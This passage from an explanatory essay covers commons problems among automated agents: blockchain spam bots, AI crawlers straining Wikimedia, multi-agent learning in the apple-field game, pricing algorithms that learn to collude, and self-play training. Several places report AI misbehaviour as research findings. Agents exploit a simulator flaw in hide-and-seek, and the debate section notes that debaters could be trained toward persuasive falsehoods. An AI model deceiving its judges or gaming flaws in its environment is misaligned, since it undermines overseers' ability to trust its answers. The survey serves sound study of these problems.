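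Catches are an imperfect measure of how many fish are left. If a government cuts the permitted catch to let a stock recover, a fishery can appear to have collapsed while its fish are increasing. Costello, Gaines and Lynham think their catch-based measure may overstate the number of collapses, which would make theirs a stricter test of catch shares. They had no worldwide data on fish stocks to use instead. In a 2010 follow-up, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues report that later studies both "reinforce and challenge" the original findings.

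### Trading bots on blockchains

Automated programs are now among the heaviest users of some shared resources, and computer logs record their activity in great detail. One example is the capacity of a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. The computers add transactions in batches called blocks. Each block has room for a limited amount of computation, which users pay for in units of "gas".

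On fast, low-fee blockchains, trading bots use much of the block space to look for arbitrage, the profit from buying something in one place and selling it at a higher price in another. Another person's trade may briefly create a price gap, and the first bot to reach it takes the profit. Bots on many of these networks can't see the trade before it enters a block, so each bot keeps sending transactions that check prices when they run and trade only if they find a gap.

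Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) follows one of these bots on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the most someone can earn by adding, leaving out or reordering transactions.) In one successful trade, the bot made 12 cents and paid a fee of 2 cents. But for every success, it sent about 350 unsuccessful transactions and used about 132 million gas. A simple arbitrage trade can take as little as 200,000 gas, so the search used roughly 650 times as much capacity as the trade needed.

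Gordon's account of free entry to a fishery explains why bots do this. Suppose a price gap is worth 10 cents, each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, and every attempt has the same chance of winning. Bots can gain by sending more attempts until there are 100, when they spend 10 cents in total to win 10 cents. If cheaper capacity halves the fee, they send 200, which doubles the amount of searching but still leaves them with no profit.

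Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked exchange prices at least four times and transferred no tokens. On the OP Mainnet network, spam used about 57% of the gas but paid only about 9% of the fees. On Base, capacity grew by 11 million gas per second between November 2024 and February 2025, and spam used almost all of the increase. Two operators produced more than 80% of the spam on Base. Ordinary users pay higher fees as a result, and the people who run the network's computers have to process every failed search.

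Flashbots concludes that this kind of trading has become the main limit on how far blockchains can grow. It recommends an auction in which bots can search off the blockchain for gaps and bid for the place right after a trade. In the example above, the winner might still bid nearly 10 cents, but the network would process one trade instead of 100 searches. The case for such an auction is sound in principle, but Flashbots is developing one itself and so has an interest in making the problem look urgent.

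Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* covers a longer period, with data from Base up to February 2026. In its sample, spam used about a quarter of the gas on Base and on another network, Arbitrum, throughout 2025. The figure may be lower because the paper covers a different period or identifies spam differently. In Category Labs' model, when user demand and capacity grow together, spam's share rises at first, then levels off.

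Its data do confirm that spam takes a large part of any added capacity. Between March 2024, when an upgrade to Ethereum made networks like Base much cheaper to run, and April 2025, the gas that spam used on Base grew 122-fold, while the gas used by everything else grew 11.2-fold.

Base has tried two remedies that economists propose for a commons. In June 2025 it cut its gas target per block from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34%, but other use also fell by 24%. In December 2025 it introduced a minimum gas price and then raised it in steps. Spam's share fell from about 26% to below 9% over the following months, while other use held steady or grew.

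A minimum price deters bots more than people because a bot pays it on hundreds of failed attempts, while a person pays it once. The timing of the fall on Base suggests that the price worked. But bots also search less when there is less trading to exploit, and Flashbots noticed that room for ordinary use on Base began to grow again in early 2025 as speculation in novelty tokens declined. The two causes are hard to separate without a similar network that kept its old price.

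Blockchain capacity fits only part of the definition of a common-pool resource. Anyone can send a transaction, and the gas one bot uses in a block isn't available to others in that block. But the next block has just as much room, so bots congest the resource without depleting it. The token game is therefore a better model than the fish war. Base is also a managed commons, since it charges for use and can change its rules. Its managers may not be eager to change them, because in Category Labs' model spam never reduces fee income and often adds to it.

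### AI crawlers on public websites

Crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their pages, create a similar problem for sites that are free to use. Companies run them to collect training material for AI models, among other purposes. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, also hosts Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million images, videos and other files. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download such files had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs.

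Crawlers cost more to serve than human readers. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, so it can deliver them cheaply to nearby readers. Crawlers also request unpopular pages, and those requests have to travel to a core data centre, which costs more. Bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this expensive traffic, so a page view by a bot causes roughly three and a half times as much of it as a page view by a person.

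The extra load also leaves less room for surges in human interest. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled and filled some of Wikimedia's connections for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues argue that Wikimedia should have been able to absorb the surge, but that growing use by bots had reduced its spare capacity.

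The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* describes crawlers requesting any address they can find, including pages outside the encyclopedia, such as those on the site where programmers report bugs. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports similar trouble at open-source software projects, many of which can't realistically sue the companies responsible.

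Wikimedia's engineers block crawlers that threaten to slow the site for readers. The foundation asks operators to use its bulk downloads where possible and sells access to large users through Wikimedia Enterprise. Under a policy it updated in April 2025, it asks each crawler downloading media files to make no more than two requests at a time and stay below 25 megabits per second.

This speed limit is a modern stint, and a tight one. A crawler that obeys it can download about 270 gigabytes a day. Even if the 144 million files averaged only one megabyte each, copying them all would take almost a year and a half. An operator in a hurry has a strong reason to ignore the limit or to disguise one crawler as several. Such disguises make the limit harder to enforce than Törbel's quota, which the village could enforce because everyone knew who owned which cows.

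In a comment on the article, the Wikipedia editor HaeB argued that the foundation was partly to blame. It had offered no bulk download of the media files for over a decade, so even a considerate company had no approved way to copy the whole collection. Mueller replied that crawlers also copy material that is already available in bulk. She suggested that their operators want one tool that works on every website and have little interest in special arrangements with Wikimedia. Both points can be right, since a bulk download would help operators who are willing to use it but give the others no reason to change.

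It is less clear that crawling makes everyone worse off in total. In a commons dilemma, extra use must do more damage than the user gains, but Mueller and colleagues measure traffic, not what the copied material is worth to the companies or their customers. Waste is easier to establish where a bulk download exists, because the company could get the same material that way at much lower cost to Wikimedia.

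Copying a Wikipedia article leaves it intact for the next reader, so the knowledge on the site is a public good. Crawlers can crowd only the servers and network connections, which Wikimedia alone pays for. Wikimedia can set rules and block users, though it can't always identify them. It is more like a landowner who can't keep everyone out than like Hardin's ten herders, who all suffer when the grass runs out.

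Crawling could also deplete Wikipedia more slowly, by reducing the number of people who volunteer to write it. Mueller and colleagues point out that attribution matters because it brings in new volunteers. If people get the same information from an AI system that doesn't credit its source, fewer of them may visit the site and start contributing. The crawlers' owners would then be depleting a resource they all depend on. Checking whether this is happening would take evidence on how many new editors arrive and how they found the site, which traffic figures don't provide.

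## Simulations with programs that learn independently

Some programs learn their behaviour by trial and error, whereas people decide how trading bots and crawlers behave. Researchers can put a group of learning programs on a simulated commons to see whether they overuse it without being programmed to.

Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, argued that programs that share a resource and use it near its capacity will ruin it, just as people do. He discussed conventions, private ownership and Hardin's mutual coercion as remedies, all drawn from the human commons.

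Giving all the programs the same goal may not prevent public-goods problems. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) showed that these problems can arise in a large system even when its designer has a single overall goal, because the programs act on local information that may be uncertain or out of date. Suppose that programs working on one problem can spend time posting hints for each other. A program that has information only about its own progress may stop posting because posting slows it down, even though its designer wanted it to help the group.

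### The apple field

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in this line of research in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). They adapted a game in which Janssen and his colleagues had people collect renewable tokens on a screen. They wanted to describe what happens when selfish programs learn side by side, not to find the best way to train them.

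Twelve agents move around a grid and receive a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A new apple can grow in an empty spot only if other apples are within two squares.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Each game, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps. If the agents pick a patch bare, it stays bare until the next episode, when the field returns to its original state. The agents keep what they have learned from one episode to the next.

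A sole user has a good reason to spare the last apple in a patch. If the apple has four empty spots around it and the user picks each new apple as soon as it appears, those spots yield 0.04 apples per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Perolat and colleagues used, this yield is worth almost 4 apples, so sparing the last apple is better than eating it unless the episode is nearly over.

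If there is a 10% chance at each step that a rival will take the last apple, the flow of new apples is worth only about a third of an apple, even if rivals leave all the new ones alone. The user then does better to eat the last apple at once, and a risk of 3% per step is enough to make this true.

Each of the twelve agents learns independently, from its own apples alone, and treats the others as part of its surroundings. It sees part of the field and has eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, standing still and firing a beam. Its rivals all look the same and it acts only on what it currently sees, so it can't punish a particular cheat or return a favour, as players with memory could in a repeated game.

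Each agent learns with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm in which a small neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random in case something else works better. The share of random actions starts at 100% and gradually falls to 10%. The algorithm keeps correcting the estimates to fit the rewards that follow. A single agent would learn in a world with fixed rules, but here twelve agents learn at once, so an action that once brought high rewards may bring low ones after the others improve.

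When the beam hits an agent, it removes that agent for 25 steps. Firing it carries no penalty, though chasing and aiming take time. The target loses only the chance to collect apples while it is away. The game with people used fines instead.

Perolat and colleagues first put a single agent on a smaller field. It learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples, much like the sole owner in Lloyd's comparison. The algorithm can therefore learn restraint when no rivals can take the apples an agent leaves.

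### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues followed the group with four measures.

- Efficiency is the total number of apples the group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if everyone collects the same amount, and about 0.08 if one of twelve agents collects everything.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest throughout the episode gives 500, while a group that strips the field at an even pace in the first 200 steps scores 100.
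- Peace is the average number of agents in play. If each of the twelve were hit ten times in an episode, it would be 9.

Apples stayed plentiful until about episode 900. The agents wandered at random at first, but they still collected nearly as many apples as they ever would. They soon learned to head for the densest patches and to stop firing the beam, since firing it earned them no reward.

From about episode 900, the agents harvested apples faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, they stripped the field about halfway through the episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

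The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. Agents learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for them, and they gradually began to fire when apples were more abundant too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. Because some agents were always out of play, the rest could harvest freely without exhausting the field.

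Learning alone did not produce this recovery. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, even late in training. In the experiment with people, fines without discussion had not increased the harvest. A fined player can keep harvesting, whereas an agent hit by the beam has to stop for 25 steps, whether or not it learns from being hit.

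In this field, each agent can become more skilled while all of them earn less. Researchers usually judge a learning program by plotting its reward over training. Here an agent's reward falls sharply after episode 900 because the eleven others have improved as well, but the curve alone could suggest a fault in the program. An agent from that period would presumably collect far more than a random one if the two shared a full field. Reward later rises again, which either restraint or a shortage of rivals could explain. Perolat and colleagues could tell which it was only because they also measured sustainability and peace.

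### Territory, inequality and too much fighting

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to stay in a small part of the field and drive the others out. Apples remained plentiful there, and it collected more than the other agents, which exhausted most of the rest of the field. People playing a similar game have also often divided the field into territories, as have the users of some real fisheries.

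Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam and built walls that divided the field into four regions. The results were less equal when it was easier to keep others out. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent that learned to guard one collected far more than the rest. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but lasted if one was richer than the others. With several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

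In the token game, equal private plots would leave every user better off. Nobody allocates the regions of the apple field, so each goes to the first agent that learns to defend it. Keeping others out can protect a region's apples but still leave most of the group with very little.

Fighting also became excessive. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that used the beam with agents that did not, and plotted the average reward of each kind in a Schelling diagram, which shows how the reward for each choice depends on how many others make it. After 500 episodes of training, each additional agent that used the beam raised the rewards of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, an agent received more reward by using the beam than by not using it, however many others used it. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for all twelve agents to use the beam, but the average reward was highest when only five did.

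A peer reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that published the paper, thought the best number of non-fighters looked closer to six than seven. With either number, the equilibrium is deficient. The agents had escaped one commons dilemma by entering another, in which each gains by fighting more than is good for the group.

### Agents with envy and guilt

The twelve agents cared only about their own apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed this by borrowing a formula from economics for people who dislike unequal results. If *r*ᵢ is an agent's own reward and *r*ⱼ is another agent's, it acts as though its reward were

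*r*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where each sum covers the other *n* − 1 agents. The first sum measures how far the agent is behind the others, and the second how far it is ahead of them. The weight α therefore represents something like envy and β something like guilt. Because agents collect apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

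Five agents shared a similar field, and each could fire a beam that reduced its own reward by 1 and, if it hit, the target's by 50. A selfish agent gains nothing directly from firing the beam, and groups of selfish agents did badly. An envious agent may gain. Suppose one agent has recently collected 10 apples and the other four have 2 each. With α at 5, the value that gave some of the best results, an envious agent among the four values its position at 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8. If it hits the leader with the beam, its own reward falls to 1, but its position improves to 1 − (5/4) × 3 = −2.75, because it is now behind only the other three, by 1 each.

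The groups sustained their apples much better with envious members, even when only one of the five was envious. That agent fined the others when they took too much, and they learned to take less. A single agent with different preferences can change the outcome for everyone if it has a powerful enough sanction, whereas Falk and colleagues had concluded that selfish users determine the outcome when there are no sanctions.

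In the example above, one fine destroys 51 units of reward in a group that has collected only 18 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that fines used up huge amounts of what the groups earned. The same thing happened in the Indiana experiments when players could punish one another but not talk.

Guilt helped only a little in the apple field, even when all five agents had it. The results were reversed in a second game, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. Groups of guilty agents did well, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning, but envy did not help. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine can teach an agent to stop picking apples because it arrives just as the agent overpicks, but it does little to make cleaning more attractive. The benefits of envy and guilt disappeared when the researchers delayed those feelings.

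### Meeting strangers

In all these experiments, the agents played with the partners they had trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced tests in which agents learn together and then meet unfamiliar ones. Agents may have learned restraint only because everyone in their group was restrained, in which case a few greedy strangers could take most of the apples.

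Three of the tests use versions of the apple field. In Commons Harvest: Open, sixteen agents share a field without defensible areas. In the Closed version, one agent can defend a room full of apples, which splits the problem into several easier ones, each with a sole owner. In the Partnership version, defending a room takes two agents, so each has to rely on the other to guard the entrance and leave enough apples.

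Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with agents that shared their rewards equally during training. Across all the tests, which include many games besides the commons, the selfish agents did better on average. Agents that shared rewards sometimes learned to cooperate only with other cooperators, and strangers could exploit them. Sharing can also make learning harder, because an agent receives a reward even when it has done nothing useful. But in the test that requires agents to clean a river, only the agents that shared rewards did significantly better than random play.

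For each test, Leibo and colleagues trained an "exploiter" to earn as much as it could for itself against the same unfamiliar agents, as a rough guide to the best possible score. In Commons Harvest: Open, exploiters sometimes fell short of the best score because several of them shared the field and the game rewards cooperation.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept all three apple tests. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a strong result on the open one, now with seven agents. Its training method favours actions that benefit both the agent and others. Five copies of the trained agent shared the field with two exploiters and scored 1.63, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish exploiter scores 1. This was the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower. The agents also did not learn from private reward alone, so the result does not show that ordinary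 independent learners would do as well.

### A different algorithm, a different ending

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) revisits agents rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves. Using DQN, the paper reproduces the earlier pattern of collapse followed by recovery, although it shows only a single run. It then switches to proximal policy optimization (PPO), now a more common choice in this kind of research. The agents again overharvested but never recovered, even with much longer training or different PPO settings.

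The cause may be that DQN stores old experience and keeps reusing it, whereas PPO learns only from recent play. Once every agent is greedy, recent play contains few examples of a healthy field, so a PPO agent has little evidence that restraint would increase its reward. Caftory and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it by giving PPO a store of old experience. Exploration is another possible cause. The DQN agents of Perolat and colleagues kept acting at random 10% of the time, while Caftory and colleagues gradually reduced the incentive for their PPO agents to vary their behaviour.

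Differences between the games make it even harder to explain why one group recovers and another does not.

| Study | Agents | Regrowth with 1 apple nearby | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Leibo and colleagues, open field | 16 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

When one apple is left in a patch, a neighbouring spot takes an average of 100 steps to grow a new one in the first game and 1,000 steps, a full episode, in the last. Picking a patch down to one apple is therefore much harder to reverse in the last game. Map size also matters. Perolat and colleagues designed their large field so that one agent could not clear it alone but several could fairly easily. On their small field, a single agent moving at random sometimes picked every apple.

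Patience has a large effect too. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the four empty spots in the earlier example would be worth only 0.36 apples, so even a sole user would eat the last apple. Even with a factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is worth less than 1% of the same reward now, so at the start of an episode an agent gives almost no weight to running out of apples halfway through. In the fish war, by contrast, each step is a season, and a user with the same discount factor would care a lot about the next few years.

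Caftory and colleagues also got PPO agents out of the collapse by replacing their rewards. After each episode, a program scores how well the whole group did. A neural network then compares pairs of episodes and learns to assign rewards to individual actions so that the better episode has the higher total. Each agent still learns separately, from its own observations, but it earns these predicted rewards instead of 1 per apple.

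In one version of the method, the network learned to give less reward for an apple with no others around it, although it was given no information about how apples regrow. This resembles the tax in the token game, except that the network estimates the charge from past episodes. Groups trained this way recovered and kept up a good harvest.

The designer must still choose what counts as doing well. When Caftory and colleagues scored groups only on efficiency, equality steadily declined in one version of the method. Scoring them on efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high without reducing the harvest. They tested only one game, with five similar agents and an exact score for every episode. The method also requires someone with the power to set every agent's reward, which is easy in a simulation but not among companies that train their programs separately.

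### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Independent learners can also escape the one-shot Nash outcome without new rewards or a beam. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, each learning only from its own profit. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the one-shot Nash price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

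Keeping prices high is a form of restraint among sellers, because each could win customers by undercutting the rest, but all of them earn less if everyone does so. The temporary price cuts work like the limited punishments in the theory of repeated games, although no one programmed them. The outcome benefits only the sellers, because their customers pay more.

The pricing programs could see the previous round's prices and respond to them, while the apple agents saw only what was in front of them and couldn't tell their rivals apart. This may be why the pricing programs learned to punish a breach and then forgive it, while the apple agents learned to fire at anyone within reach. However, the two games differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory.

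### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can prove that a result is possible under known assumptions. In the apple field simulation, selfish programs ruined a resource though no one had programmed them to overuse it, and they later recovered without talk or agreements. We can't infer from this how often either happens elsewhere. The evidence from the simulation itself is also sometimes thin. One NIPS reviewer had to ask how many runs the main curves represented, and two wanted the code so that others could reproduce the results.

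Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough to manage a commons, since animals manage shared resources without much reasoning. They also note that their agents can't, for example, bargain, build consensus or appeal to a local official. A reviewer doubted that people could learn much about human thinking from such a simple model. The model matches human behaviour in one respect, the formation of territories, which makes it a useful source of hypotheses about people, but different processes can lead to the same pattern.

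The recovery also depended on conditions that few real users have. About 600 episodes passed between the start of the collapse and the start of the recovery, and the field was fully restored for each one. Fishers who destroy a stock cannot start again with a new one hundreds of times. A herder also usually cannot remove his neighbours for a while without paying a fine or provoking revenge.

In the simulations with DQN and PPO, a change of algorithm turned a recovery into a permanent collapse, so a company that plans to release learning programs can't safely rely on someone else's simulation. It would need to test its own programs with the mix of agents they are likely to meet. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. They recommend measuring the other agents'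 rewards as well, because a fleet could do well for itself while slowing everyone else down.

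## Multi-agent interaction as a training method

In the apple-field experiments, researchers rewarded each agent for its own apples and studied what happened to the group. Developers also let learning agents interact to produce a single capable agent. They choose the game and the rewards, let the agents play, and keep the one they need. The opponents only provide practice, and the developers can delete them afterwards.

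Self-play can produce a superhuman chess program, but this does not show that selfish learners will preserve a shared resource such as a fishery. Nor does their failure to preserve one, as when they strip a field of apples, show that interaction is a poor way to train agents.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers on multi-agent learning often left their purpose unstated, which made their results hard to compare. They identified five purposes:

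- Computational work uses learning to calculate properties of a game, such as its equilibria.
- Descriptive work asks how people, animals or organizations learn when others are learning too.
- Normative work asks which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another.
- Cooperative prescriptive work designs agents that run one system together and all receive the same payoff.
- Non-cooperative prescriptive work designs an agent that earns a high reward among the others it is likely to meet.

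Research on the commons is mostly descriptive. Descriptive work succeeds if it correctly explains what a group does, even when the group ruins itself, whereas prescriptive work succeeds only if the agents perform well. In cooperative prescriptive work, whether an agent could gain by choosing differently hardly matters, because the designer decides what each agent does.

Stone (2007) replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that the field is broader than this game-theoretic framing. Some recent work supports his view, since training a language model on games to improve its mathematics doesn't fit neatly into any of the five purposes.

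| | Studying a commons | Training through interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward | The situation, or each agent's owner | The designer |
| What the researcher keeps | A record of how the whole group behaved | Usually one trained agent |
| What counts as success | A correct account of the outcome, good or bad | An agent that does the designer's task well |
| What a collapse means | A finding about the incentives or the way the agents learn | A failed run or a badly chosen game |
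| Who can repair it | The users, or an authority over them | The designer, who can change the rewards and start again |

### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. (Some evaluations, such as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study of an energy reserve, use the word for copies of one model that interact without any training.)

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses those estimates to search ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would have suggested. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself this way. The network then learns to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games, which makes the next search stronger.

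Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that self-play always supplies an opponent of suitable strength. But an agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat older ones, and may keep learning and forgetting the same tricks. Developers therefore usually keep a varied collection of old versions as opponents.

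Developers now train language models through self-play, often to improve skills that have little to do with the game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by having it play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Self-play raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also did worse than self-play, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

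*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new games, so that training would not depend on three handmade ones. A second model programmed each game again from the same rules, and *GameSmith* rejected any game whose two versions produced different outcomes. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 45.5 to 64.9 on a set of 13 tests. The first 17 points of that gain came from imitating a larger model's games, and only the last 2.4 came from self-play. Imitating the same larger model on non-game reasoning problems gave 15.3 points, so most of the improvement probably came from having a good teacher rather than from competition.

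A designer can also change a reward that produces bad habits, which fishers who earn more by obstructing each other cannot easily do. Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, used self-play to train programs that decide when a racing car should stop for new tyres and how to use its fuel and battery. They found that a reward for victory alone makes training unstable and leads the agents to concentrate on obstructing each other. They replaced it with a reward based on the gap between the cars on every lap, plus a bonus for winning.

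### Competition that generates harder tasks

A player can learn more from an opponent than from a fixed task. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a solitary version of Go, in which the player tries to enclose as much territory as possible. The solution is to place stones all along the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Two-player Go has occupied people for thousands of years because each player's improvement gives the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

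Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, produced one with hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, each hider received 1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Nobody received anything for using the boxes or ramps, but the agents' strategies went through six stages:

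1. The seekers chased, and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls of the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After about 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.
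6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when agents locked the ramps. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding, so competition can expose flaws in a simulation as well as produce useful skills. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the layout less, and agents trained on much smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps.

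The agents' skills transferred only modestly to other tasks. On several separate tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster or finished with higher scores than agents trained from scratch, but Baker and colleagues describe the differences as not drastic.

Average reward is a poor measure of progress in this kind of training. In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so the average is zero whether the players are beginners or experts. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Developers need other measures, such as matches against older versions of the agents or tests outside the game. On a commons, by contrast, the average reward directly shows whether the group is better or worse off.

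### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another use of competition in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for questions whose answers are too hard for people to check directly. Two models defend different answers and take turns making short arguments. A human judge then decides which model gave more true and useful information, and one model wins what the other loses.

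Suppose the question is about a long contract that the judge has no time to read. If one model misquotes a clause, the other can point to it, and the judge has to read only that clause. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would usually be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

"AI safety via debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time.

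A debater's reward depends on what convinces the judge, which may not be what is true. If people find a confident falsehood more persuasive than a dull correction, debate will train models to produce confident falsehoods.

### Why self-play works best in two-player zero-sum games

Self-play has a firm mathematical basis in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the first player earns 3 on average in a Nash equilibrium of such a game. The second player can't do better by changing strategy, so it is already holding the first player to as little as possible. If the first player kept the same strategy, it would therefore earn at least 3 on average against any other opponent.

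Suppose the game has another equilibrium. The first player could use the same strategy and get at least 3, so this equilibrium must also give the first player at least 3. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot give more. All the equilibria therefore have the same value, and an agent that learns an equilibrium strategy through self-play is guaranteed at least that value against any opponent.

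MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define a strategy's vulnerability as the most its reward could fall if it met new opponents after training. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of zero. In the token game, a user who has learned to put in 8 tokens earns a surplus of 16 when the seven others do the same. If seven newcomers take their place and each put in all 25 of their tokens, he loses 222, so the strategy's vulnerability is 238.

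Even in a zero-sum game, a developer has to be careful about which version of an agent to keep. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the best reply to its previous version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that in games of this type, average play over time approaches the equilibrium, but the latest strategy never settles. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is an equal mix of all three moves, so a developer who kept only the final version would have an agent that is easy to beat.

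A commons is a general-sum game, in which the players' total reward can rise or fall. Such games typically have several equilibria with different rewards, as *A-PSRO* (2023) notes. When patient users play the token game repeatedly, one equilibrium gives them a surplus of 40.5 each per round and another gives them only 16 each. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, no procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that self-play in these games can cycle and produce strategies that others easily exploit. Even if learning reaches an equilibrium, it may be the one with a surplus of 16 each.

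Self-play can still work well without a guarantee, and programs that used it have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright show that a strategy's vulnerability is limited if the game is close to a collection of two-player zero-sum contests and meets a further condition on its equilibria. Their experiments with a small poker game suggest that poker is close enough. A fishery is not close to such a collection, because all the fishers can gain or lose together.

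### The token game with a team reward

Imagine that eight programs play the token game, each with a reward equal to its own surplus. The Nash equilibrium is 64 tokens and gives the group a rent of 128. A researcher studying the commons would report that as the result. A designer who controls all eight programs could instead give every one of them the group's whole rent as its reward,

18*X* − 0.25*X*²,

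which is largest when *X* is 36. Every program now gains by adding a token when the total is below 36 and by withdrawing one when it is above. All the equilibria therefore have 36 tokens in the resource and a rent of 324. The designer has reached the social optimum without changing the resource or the programs' ability to learn.

This team reward determines the total but not how the programs should divide it. Eight programs with 4.5 tokens each do as well as two with 18 each and six with none. The programs may also have trouble reaching a total of 36. If all eight respond at once to a total of 64, each does best by withdrawing completely, so the total falls to zero. If all eight then respond to zero, each puts in its full 25. Gradual adjustment avoids these swings.

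A team reward also makes it hard for a program to learn which of its own actions helped, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose all eight programs have been putting in 8 tokens and one of them tries 9. This lowers the group's rent by about 14. But if the other seven are also experimenting, each choosing 7 or 9 at random, their combined choices typically move the rent up or down by about 37. The program has to try the ninth token many times before it can detect the effect, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

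David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then researchers at NASA, developed a solution now known as the difference reward. Each agent receives the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent. For a program that puts in *x* tokens while the others put in *Y*, this is

*x*(18 − 0.25*x* − 0.5*Y*).

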